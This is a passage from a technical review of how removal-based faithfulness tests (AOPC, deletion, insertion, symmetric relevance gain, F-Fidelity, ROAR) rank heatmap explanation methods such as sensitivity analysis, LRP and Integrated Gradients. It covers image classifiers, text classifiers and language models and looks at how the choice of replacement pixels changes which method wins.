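A test could also suit LRP because of how it treats sign, not only because of conservation. AOPC rises as the class score falls. Removing evidence against the class tends to raise that score, so a heatmap that ranks such evidence highly gets a lower AOPC. LRP keeps the sign and ranks these regions last, whereas sensitivity analysis discards it and may rank them first, as it did with pixel B in the toy network. The comparison didn't include a signed gradient, although Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed one, so we can't tell how much of the poor result came from the missing sign.

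The missing sign is unlikely to fully explain sensitivity analysis's poor scores. The deconvolution heatmaps in this comparison also had no sign, because they went through the same colour pooling, but they still beat the random control on every collection.

The test also doesn't match what the gradient measures, because it makes large changes in arbitrary directions, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in one particular direction. Samek and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". The test is therefore a poor measure of how well a heatmap describes local sensitivity. But people usually read these heatmaps as showing which pixels a decision is based on, and the test is a reasonable way to check that claim.

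The 2020 experiment is some evidence against a built-in bias, because LRP didn't win outright. It used a simple inpainting algorithm, which fills each gap from the surrounding pixels, instead of random noise. On both networks, the score fell by far the fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, but then it levelled off. In one photograph of a dog, removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the score, although the picture looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues concluded that Integrated Gradients had in effect produced an adversarial example, an image altered in small ways that fool the classifier.

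They may be right about the dog, but in 2015 the same group defined a good heatmap as one that produced a steep early fall. Here they treated such a fall as a warning sign when a rival method produced it. If fooling the classifier can cause a fast fall, a high AOPC doesn't always mean that a heatmap has found the evidence. The experiment didn't include a plain gradient, so it can't confirm or correct sensitivity analysis's last place.

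### Deleting words instead of pixels

The removal test works on text too, with words in place of pixels. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), Arras, Horn and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, and it reached 80.2% accuracy. The network received each word as a list of 300 numbers, and they deleted a word by setting all 300 to zero. For sensitivity analysis, they scored a word by the sum of its 300 squared derivatives. For LRP, they added up the word's 300 relevance values and kept the sign.

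Two experiments used a total of 4,963 test documents, all at least 100 words long after processing. The first experiment deleted words from the documents that the network had classified correctly, starting with the highest-scoring words. Sensitivity analysis did fairly well here. Accuracy fell significantly faster than it did with random deletion, averaged over ten runs, but it fell faster still with LRP.

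The second experiment used the documents that the network had got wrong. Each word was scored for the true topic, and the lowest-scoring words were deleted first to see whether the network would then get the topic right. With LRP, accuracy rose, because the lowest-scoring words were evidence against the true topic. With sensitivity analysis, accuracy rose less than when words were deleted at random.

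A working sensitivity heatmap should produce this result, even though it looks like another failure. The lowest-scoring words are the ones to which the network hardly reacts, so deleting them should change little. The experiment shows that sensitivity analysis can't find evidence against a class, which follows from its definition. It doesn't show that the method ranks words badly. Arras and colleagues themselves attributed the gap partly to the fact that sensitivity scores have no sign. In one document, LRP scored the word "ride" as strong evidence against every topic except motorcycles, while sensitivity analysis gave it a mildly positive score.

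Samek and colleagues compared the two methods again in their 2017 overview, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They said they would evaluate both on three tasks, but they gave removal curves for only two. For images, they repeated the ILSVRC2012 test with 5,040 images and a newer network, GoogLeNet, and the score fell much faster with LRP than with sensitivity analysis. For text, they deleted words from 4,154 documents in the same newsgroup collection, and accuracy again fell more with LRP. For the third task, recognising human actions in video, they showed LRP heatmaps of a person doing sit-ups, but no removal test or sensitivity heatmap.

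The early evidence against sensitivity analysis in removal tests comes from two kinds of data, and the results are consistent. They aren't independent replications, though, because three of LRP's inventors also worked on the 2016 text experiment.

### Vision transformers

All of these removal tests used convolutional networks from the 2010s. Many current image classifiers, and nearly all language models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as patches of an image or fragments of words. A mechanism called attention controls how much information passes to each piece from the others.

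*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen methods, including sensitivity analysis, on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using 1,000 ImageNet images. One of its tests was faithfulness correlation, which works on random sets of pixels. The methods' scores on this test barely differed, so they don't justify ranking sensitivity analysis last.

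The settings Nishankar and colleagues used may be part of the reason. They drew only 20 random sets per image, and each set covered less than half a percent of the picture. They also took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it. Methods that normally keep the sign, such as Integrated Gradients, were therefore scored without it, as sensitivity analysis is, and lost information that could have improved their scores. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration.

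Other recent work on vision transformers tends to leave the plain gradient out of its main comparison. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* notes low insertion scores for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and moves all three to a supplementary table. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) included SmoothGrad but not the plain gradient. They replaced pixels with the mean colour, least relevant first, and computed the area under the curve of the class probability, so higher is better. In a second test, they kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels, filled in the rest from neighbouring pixels, and recorded the remaining probability. The table gives both results in percent for ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and SEAMS is the paper's own method.

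| Method | Removal, ViT | Removal, DeiT-III | Top 10% kept, ViT | Top 10% kept, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Gradient times input | 41.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 | 46.1 | 54.8 | 50.6 |
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 76.3 |

SmoothGrad had the lowest score in three of the four columns. On DeiT-III, it was just one point behind AttnLRP in the removal test, but 37 points behind when only the top 10% of pixels remained. SEAMS's lead is expected, because it searches directly for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output, which is close to what both tests measure.

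The choice of replacement value also matters on transformers. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran deletion on a vision transformer with nine replacement values and found that the ranking of methods depended too much on that choice to be reliable.

### Language models

The plain gradient has done best in tests on language models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested it with a random control on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences from reviews (SST2), and answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

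One test deleted words in steps of 5%, starting with those the heatmap ranked most important, and measured how likely the model was to change its answer. A higher score is better, because deleting the words that matter most should change the answer early. The insertion version of the test puts words back. There a lower score is better, because putting back the words that matter most should quickly restore the original answer.

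| Model and task | Deletion: gradient | Deletion: random | Deletion: best method | Insertion: gradient | Insertion: random | Insertion: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.262 | 0.136 | 0.172 | 0.083 |
| Llama, SST2 | 0.274 | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.222 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.099 |
| Mistral, IMDb | 0.190 | 0.189 | 0.272 | 0.106 | 0.185 | 0.086 |
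| Mistral, SST2 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.355 | 0.209 | 0.265 | 0.186 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.306 | 0.234 | 0.306 | 0.104 | 0.223 | 0.104 |

On the two sentiment tasks, deleting words by gradient was no better than deleting them at random. It was slightly worse in three of the four cases, but the gaps are about 0.01 and have no error bars, so they may be noise. On BoolQ, the gradient was the best method with Mistral and within 0.001 of the best with Llama. On insertion, it beat the random control in every comparison, and with Mistral it had the best average of all the methods, at 0.140 against 0.224 for random.

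A heatmap can score badly on deletion and well on insertion if the text contains duplicate evidence, as the photograph of two dogs did in the previous section. A film review often repeats its verdict. If the gradient ranks one damning phrase at the top and another near the bottom, restoring the first is enough to bring back the model's answer, but deleting it changes little because the second is still there. This explanation would fit the results, although the experiment didn't test it.

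Raw attention weights and Value Zeroing scored best on the sentiment tasks. Value Zeroing has a natural advantage because it blanks out one word at a time inside the model and measures the effect, which is close to running the deletion test itself. Huang and Chan note that it should in theory get the highest possible score if the test tracked the probability of the answer rather than whether the answer changed.

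They also found that the random control beat the gradient in one case because of a flaw in the test. An earlier "soft" version of the removal test keeps each word with a probability equal to its heatmap value. A heatmap with high values everywhere therefore keeps more of the text, even if the values are in the wrong places. With Llama on IMDb, the random heatmap kept 80 words on average and the gradient kept 21. The random heatmap scored 0.132 and the gradient 0.087 on how well the remaining words preserved the model's output.

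Huang and Chan corrected this by raising all the values in a heatmap to a common power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. After the correction, the gradient beat the random control on IMDb with both models.

The corrected test was also run on a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, with two added tasks in which the model writes free text. On average, the gradient ranked second of eight methods at keeping the words that preserve the output, scoring 0.603 against 0.510 for random selection. When the test removed the important words instead, the gradient ranked third and barely beat random selection, 0.385 to 0.377. That lead came entirely from the two writing tasks. On IMDb, SST2 and BoolQ, removing words at random changed the output more than removing the words the gradient ranked highest.

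## Does the choice of replacement pixels decide which method wins?

Deleting a word leaves a shorter text, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a removal test on images has to replace the pixels it removes. The choice of replacement can change how the test ranks heatmap methods, including which one comes first.

Replacing pixels can lower the class score for two reasons. The replacement may have destroyed information that the classifier was using, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It may also have produced an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, which may change the output regardless of what the removed pixels contained. AOPC, deletion and insertion do not separate these two effects.

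### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The second effect can be very large. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and gave the images to a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When a random half of each image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which looks a bit like a photograph scattered with black squares.

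The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original photograph.

Jain and colleagues then ran a removal test on four heatmaps. Three came from LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off and scores each region by its effect. They explained the ResNet-50, a copy trained from a different random start, and a different kind of network. The fourth heatmap was random. Removing pixels according to each heatmap changed the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the test did not distinguish an explanation of the right model from noise.

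*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that the random control can do extra damage because removing pixels at random leaves scattered holes, which form a pattern that the classifier treats as evidence. Removing one compact area confuses the classifier less. A method that loses to the random control may therefore still have ranked the pixels better than chance. This might partly explain why sensitivity analysis scored below the control on SUN397, but its heatmaps are scattered too, so removing the pixels they mark could also have done extra damage.

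### No filling is neutral

In an appendix to their 2015 comparison, Samek and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement pixels on SUN397. Blurring each region lightly left the class score fairly high, because a light blur keeps much of the local detail. Filling the region with the average colour for that part of the picture didn't lower the score abruptly either. Two kinds of random noise lowered it much faster, but they also lowered it more when they replaced the regions that the heatmap ranked lowest. All four tests used LRP heatmaps, so they don't show whether another method would have scored better with different replacement pixels.

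Brocki and Chung (2022) point out in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* that a small blur radius creates almost no artefacts but removes almost no information, while a very large one turns the image into a nearly uniform colour. They chose a radius of 14 pixels because blurring whole images that much reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

A filling taken from another photograph looks realistic on its own, but it contradicts its surroundings and may show an object from another class. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that such fillings made the probability of the original class fall steeply even when they replaced randomly chosen regions. The probability fell least when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled the regions.

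Blücher and colleagues also measured how much each design choice affects the average probability left under random removal. The filling mattered most, with a typical spread of 0.188, against 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. The classifier still matters, though. Two ResNet-50s reacted very differently to patches of the mean colour. One had been trained with a newer recipe that used heavily altered images, and had learned to ignore blank patches.

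### Eleven replacement values

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues tested more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion test. They had eleven replacement values in all:

- zero, or a randomly chosen colour
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- the data set's mean colour, its median colour, or the mean colour of the image itself
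- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- two versions of the image with its spatial frequencies scrambled

The deletion ranking changed substantially with the replacement pixel value, so a developer could make a method look good by choosing the right value. The insertion ranking, computed from 14,000 heatmaps, hardly changed, so insertion seems to be the better test.

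Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the Deletion score came from images that were not yet strongly off-distribution. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and about 80% of its score came from strongly off-distribution images.

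They concluded that insertion mostly gives high scores to heatmaps that get the network out of this abnormal state in the fewest steps. That would explain why the choice of canvas makes so little difference, but they didn't test the explanation separately. The insertion ranking would still have some value, because if restoring a few pixels is enough for the network to recognise a dog again, those pixels probably carry evidence for the class. But the ranking's stability doesn't show whether the same pixels mattered in the intact photograph.

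Most of the replacements they checked were not neutral either, because the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the replacement pixels. The existing replacements also involved a trade-off, since those that removed more information, as measured by the drop in the logits, made the images less like the training data.

Developers still use both tests. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to generate heatmaps that score well on them, so any preference introduced by the choice of replacement pixels becomes part of the heatmaps.

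### Even a linear model gives two answers

Picard and colleagues also showed that the disagreement doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks. In a linear model, the gradient is simply the list of weights, and replacing pixel i, whose value is x, with a value r has an exact effect:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad \text{fall in the logit}=w_i\,(x_i-r_i)$$

The deletion score is best when the pixels whose replacement lowers the class score most come first. On a linear model with zero as the replacement, replacing a pixel lowers the class score by the pixel's weight times its value, so gradient times input gives an optimal ranking. Integrated Gradients with a black reference, occlusion, and RISE, which averages the class score over many randomly masked copies of the image, all give the same ranking.

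For noise, *Back to the Baseline* states that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal instead. This result needs some correction. The "gradient" in the proof keeps its sign, so it isn't sensitivity analysis. The proof also adds noise to each pixel, whereas the experiments put noise in the pixel's place. And the order is backwards. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens a pixel by one half on average:

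$$\text{average fall}=-\tfrac12\,w_i$$

Replacing a pixel that has a positive weight raises the logit, because the noise brightens pixels on average. Replacing the pixels with the largest positive weights first, as the paper proposes, therefore gives the worst possible deletion score, and the best order starts with the most negative weights. The paper's order would be right if the noise darkened pixels on average.

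Even after the correction, no single ranking is best for both tests, except by coincidence. The best ranking depends only on the weights when the experimenter adds noise, but it also depends on the pixel values when the experimenter replaces pixels with zeros.

Noise with an average of zero brings out what sensitivity analysis measures. Such noise is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it, so the average fall is zero for every pixel and all rankings get the same expected deletion score. But the logit still moves. If the noise is independent for each pixel and has standard deviation σ, the typical (root-mean-square) change after adding it to a set S of pixels is

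$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}$$

For a single pixel, the typical change in the score is σ times the size of the weight, so a pixel with a weight of −4 typically changes the score twice as much as one with a weight of 2. Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient produces the largest typical change at every step. In a linear model, sensitivity analysis therefore correctly identifies the pixels that would move the score most, in either direction, if disturbed. Deletion with black pixels instead tests whether a method finds the pixels whose removal would lower the score most.

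The gradient therefore scores poorly partly because of what the test measures. This is also true of the 2015 comparison, even though it filled the squares with noise. Replacing a pixel with noise whose mean is m lowers a linear model's logit by w(x − m) on average, so the drop still depends on the pixel's value. Samek and colleagues also averaged over ten draws of noise and let rises cancel falls. In a linear model, this would have removed most of the disturbance that sensitivity analysis ranks. The algebra doesn't hold for a deep network, so how much of the effect carries over is unknown.

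### Where sensitivity analysis lands when the filling changes

Blücher and colleagues tested this on deep networks and included sensitivity analysis in its usual unsigned form. The table ranks three of their methods, best first, with two types of replacement pixels and both orders of removal.

| Order of removal | Patches from training images | Diffusion inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | Integrated Gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis | LRP, sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients |
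| Least relevant first | LRP, sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis |

Integrated Gradients comes either first or last. Sensitivity analysis never wins, but it is second in half the cases.

The full experiment used 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 set-ups, which combined five fillings, four numbers of regions and two classifiers. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. With fillings that made the class probability collapse quickly, the random control beat established methods in both removal orders.

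Their remedy is to combine the two orders. A destructive filling lowers the curve so fast, even for random removal, that a good heatmap has little room to do better when the most relevant regions go first. A mild filling leaves little room when the least relevant go first. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) subtracts one area under the curve from the other:

$$\text{SRG}=A_{\text{least first}}-A_{\text{most first}}$$

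If random removal leaves an average probability of 0.2, a heatmap can gain at most 0.2 over the control in one direction and 0.8 in the other. The SRG adds the two gains, which cancels out the control's value, so a random heatmap scores zero and the theoretical maximum is always 1. Samek and colleagues had described the area between the two curves in their 2015 appendix, but according to Blücher and colleagues, nobody had followed up on it.

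The SRG reduced the number of rankings from 17 and 23 to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring, low-ranked methods. It also gave these scores for a ResNet-50, with 25 regions and a simple inpainting algorithm:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Sensitivity analysis, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, without sign | 0.24 |
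| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input, without sign | 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

Sensitivity analysis scores well above chance here and slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients. The linear model would not have predicted this, because its best ranking for a fixed filling always depends on the pixel values. The result also surprised Blücher and colleagues, who suspect that averaging gradients over a region gives a clear enough signal. The sign probably matters too, because positive and negative values in the same region cancel in a signed average. Dropping the sign raised the score of gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19.

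Picard and colleagues retested the SRG with twelve methods and ten replacement values, and the ranking still changed with the filling. They attributed the difference between their results and those of Blücher and colleagues to the latter's fillings, which they thought removed too little information. This may not fully explain the difference, because the patches from training images had made the class probability fall steeply. Even a ranking that stays the same across fillings could be wrong.

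Brocki and Chung tried to estimate how much of the damage came from artefacts. They blurred the most important pixels of each image first and recorded the lost accuracy as an area, F. They did the same with the least important pixels first, which gave a second area, U. Then they repeated both tests with heatmaps borrowed from randomly chosen other images. A borrowed heatmap says nothing about the image it is applied to, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information, and any difference between them must come from artefacts. This gives an upper limit on the artefacts' share of F:

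$$F_{\text{artefact}}\le U+\big(F_{\text{borrowed}}-U_{\text{borrowed}}\big)$$

With up to 20% of the pixels blurred on a ResNet-50, this left the following ranges for the loss due to missing information, in hundredths:

| Method | Estimated range |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 5.8–6.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 5.5–5.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.5–4.8 |
| Plain gradient | 3.4–3.8 |
| Random control | 1.3–2.1 |

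The plain gradient came last of the four methods but clearly beat the control. If artefacts are equally strong with borrowed heatmaps, as the calculation assumes, they can't explain why it came last here. It may still have come last because the gradient measures something different from what the test measures.

### More realistic fillings

Inpainting seems the obvious solution because it leaves a picture that looks intact. *IBO* (2024) uses a diffusion model to inpaint microscope images of tissue, where a black square would not resemble anything in the training data.

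But a good inpainting model may restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful heatmap marks the snow, the inpainting model replaces it with more snow, and the class score barely changes. If the test removes the dog instead, the model may fill the gap with snow and add evidence for "husky". In another example, removing two very different sets of pixels led to almost the same reconstructed picture, so the heatmaps that selected them would get similar deletion scores.

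This also makes it harder to interpret the result that diffusion inpainting preserves the class probability best under random removal. Blücher and colleagues took it as a sign of reliable images, but the generator could equally have restored what the test was meant to remove, and we can't tell which from the probability alone.

Picard and colleagues concluded that a filling should depend on the classifier but not on the image. To build one, they started from an image with the average frequency content of the data set and optimised it until the units in the network's second-to-last layer were as close to zero as possible. The logits then come almost entirely from the constants in the last layer, so the classifier has almost no evidence for any class. The images built this way for nine networks were visibly different from one another.

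This filling removed more information than the standard ones while keeping the images closer to the training data. This is partly by construction, because the optimisation targets the internal signals that determine both the logits and the distance measure. The optimisation also makes the image as a whole empty for the network, but a patch from it placed in a photograph may not be. It may not find the best solution, and a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of heatmaps is correct.

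### Preparing the classifier for missing pixels

The other approach is to change how the classifier handles gaps. Vision transformers can skip patches altogether. When Jain and colleagues left patches out, a small vision transformer mostly kept its predictions or changed them to related classes. The removal test that had failed on the ResNet-50 now ranked the transformer's own LIME heatmap first, ahead of those for other models, and removing patches in the random heatmap's order did little damage to its predictions. Convolutional networks can't skip patches, but a ResNet-50 also became much more stable when the team retrained it with half the patches missing at random.

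*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general test. It fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with a random part removed, up to a fraction β of the image. These random removals don't depend on any heatmap, which avoids a problem, covered in the next section, with retraining on heatmap-altered images. The test then removes a random subset of the highest-ranked pixels, but never more than β of the image, so the copy has seen gaps of that size before. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 10%, and the test is set to remove half of the top 400, the limit reduces the number removed from 200 to 100.

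To check whether the test works, Zheng and colleagues took a heatmap and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise. More noise should make the heatmap worse, so the correct ranking is known. The table gives the rank correlation between the test's ranking and the correct one for ResNet classifiers when the most relevant pixels are replaced first. The signs are reversed from the original so that 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means exactly reversed order.

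| Images and starting heatmap | Ordinary removal | Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary removal ranked the Grad-CAM heatmaps almost backwards, so the noisier ones tended to score better. F-Fidelity ranked them much more accurately, though not perfectly. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, all the tests recovered the right order in these four cases. In most of these cases, removing only some of the top pixels was also enough to get the order right, and fine-tuning didn't improve the result.

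The experiment tested only whether added noise could be detected, which is easier than comparing two different methods. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, object that F-Fidelity and similar tests alter the model they are supposed to explain. The fine-tuned copy may rely on different pixels from the original, in which case a heatmap faithful to the original would score lower. The paper found that such tests are poor at distinguishing a compact heatmap from one that also marks many unnecessary pixels.

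### A check on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the choice of replacement pixels matters in a medical setting in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their vision transformer classified three-dimensional MRI scans of single breasts as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing, and the model classified 57% of these correctly.

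They ran the deletion test in steps of 5%, with four ways of removing parts of each scan. The first two replaced them with "black" or "white", values far outside the range of the test scans. The third used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the removed patches inside the transformer, so it needs no replacement value. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

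| Heatmap | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The winning method changes with the replacement, but the top two are at most 0.010 apart and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The four methods otherwise stay in the same order. Poolpol and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement. The replacement has a much larger effect on whether the test can distinguish a heatmap from chance. With black pixels, all scores fall within 0.012 of each other, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than the random control. With attention masking, every method beats the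 control by at least 0.095. Filling with the lowest intensity in the scan also separates the methods from the control well, so a fixed value can be useful if it lies within the normal range.

Grad-CAM did well partly because it was given the class to explain. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its heatmaps over the three classes, its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. They averaged the heatmaps to compare Grad-CAM fairly with methods that use only attention weights, which produce the same heatmap for every class. They didn't test the plain gradient.

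## What changes when the model is retrained on the altered images?

Replacement pixels can mislead a classifier that never saw them in training. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by training a new classifier on images that already have the pixels missing. If patches of the same flat colour appear in images of every class, the new network can learn that they mean nothing, and any accuracy it loses should come from the missing information. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It runs as follows:

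1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image, using the logit of the class that the classifier predicts.
3. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour of the data set.
4. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.
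6. Do the same with a random ranking.

Lower accuracy means a better heatmap method. ROAR can't rate the heatmap of a single image, because the new network's accuracy depends on the whole data set.

### Sixteen features with a known answer

Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data for which they knew the right ranking. Each example has 16 features, and its label y depends on whether a hidden number z is positive:

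$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=1\ \text{if}\ z>0$$

Only the first four entries in the list a are nonzero, so only four features carry signal. The noise η affects all 16 features in fixed proportions given by d, and ε adds a little more noise. The paper fitted a linear model and removed features in the correct order, in random order and in the reverse of the correct order, which is the worst possible ranking.

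Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the worst ranking, so an experimenter could have mistaken that ranking for a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level while the 12 uninformative features were removed, and fell only when the informative ones began to be removed.

This is a good argument for retraining if the aim is to find out which features contain information about the label, but it is less convincing if the aim is to explain the original model. Suppose one feature is signal plus noise and another is the same noise alone. An accurate model subtracts the second from the first, so it relies on a feature that contains no information about the label by itself. Replacing that feature does break the model. The shared noise in the toy data is about ten times as strong as the signal, so the linear model would have benefited from doing something similar. The "worst" ranking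 may therefore not have been the worst description of what the model used.

### The main experiment

The full experiment tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For each combination of ranking, collection and the five fractions, Hooker and colleagues made one data set without the top-ranked pixels and another with only those pixels. They trained a ResNet-50 five times on each of the 540 altered data sets.

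In the random control, 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph were replaced at random, and the retrained network still classified 63.53% of the test images correctly. The original network classified only 0.5% of such images correctly. Most of the accuracy lost in a test without retraining can therefore come from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images. In an earlier version of the experiment, a network trained on ImageNet with 99% of the pixels missing reached 45.4% accuracy.

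The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent with 90% of the pixels removed. The Sobel filter is a simple edge detector that doesn't use the classifier.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random control | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Signed gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
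| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The signed gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random control and an edge detector. Hooker and colleagues wrote that this held for every fraction of pixels removed, but in their own figures, Guided Backpropagation beat the random control by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all three collections when only 10% were removed.

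Averaging over noisy copies did not improve results by itself. On Food 101, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.4 points. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than all the other methods. A later section examines why.

### "Worse than random" describes the signed ranking

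Sensitivity analysis ranks pixels in the same order as the squared gradient, so the signed gradient in that table is a different method. In the earlier ImageNet experiment, with 90% of the pixels removed, the retrained network reached 67.8% accuracy with the signed gradient, 63.7% with the random control and 62.3% with the squared gradient. Sensitivity analysis therefore did slightly better than chance, since its accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the random control's.

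The data sets that kept only the top-ranked pixels help to explain the difference. Keeping the top 10% of a signed ranking leaves the pixels with the most positive gradients. Removing the top 90% leaves the pixels with the most negative ones. Both leave a tenth of the image, so we can compare the retrained networks' accuracy directly:

| Pixels left in each image | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
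|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive 10% | 57.5 | 78.8 | 67.6 |
| Most negative 10% | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Random 10% | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |

The two ends of the ranking are almost equally useful to the new network, and both are more useful than a random tenth. By the time 90% of the pixels are gone, a random order has removed about nine tenths of the strongly negative pixels, but the signed order hasn't removed any of them. That is enough to put it below the random control. (DiffROAR, which comes up in a later section, turns a comparison between the two ends of a ranking into a score.)

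Some of the gain from squaring might come from how Hooker and colleagues combined the colour channels. They replaced each removed pixel with the mean of each channel, but they don't explain how they combined a pixel's three derivatives into one rank. If they added the signed derivatives, a positive red value could have cancelled a negative blue one, whereas squaring the derivatives before adding them would have prevented this.

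*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the signed test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, another collection of small photographs. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again all did worse than the random control when 90% of the pixels were removed. On CIFAR-10, for example, the retrained network reached 74.1% accuracy with the gradient and 63.3% with the random control.

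They traced the problem to features that several classes share. Suppose a data set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 60 of the cats and 50 of the dogs wear a collar. The collar barely helps to tell cats from dogs, but the classifier uses it as weak evidence for "cat". The heatmaps therefore give the collar a positive value in the cat images, where the test removes it, and a negative value in the dog images, where it stays. In the altered images only dogs wear collars, so the new network can identify half the dogs with certainty from a feature that was nearly useless before.

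One remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues did this on ImageNet, retraining only the network's last layer on a tenth of the training images. Ranked this way, their gradient method is sensitivity analysis in the usual sense. The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing the most relevant pixels, for a ResNet-50 and a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

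| Pixels removed | ResNet-50, sensitivity analysis | ResNet-50, random | Swin, sensitivity analysis | Swin, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.2 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
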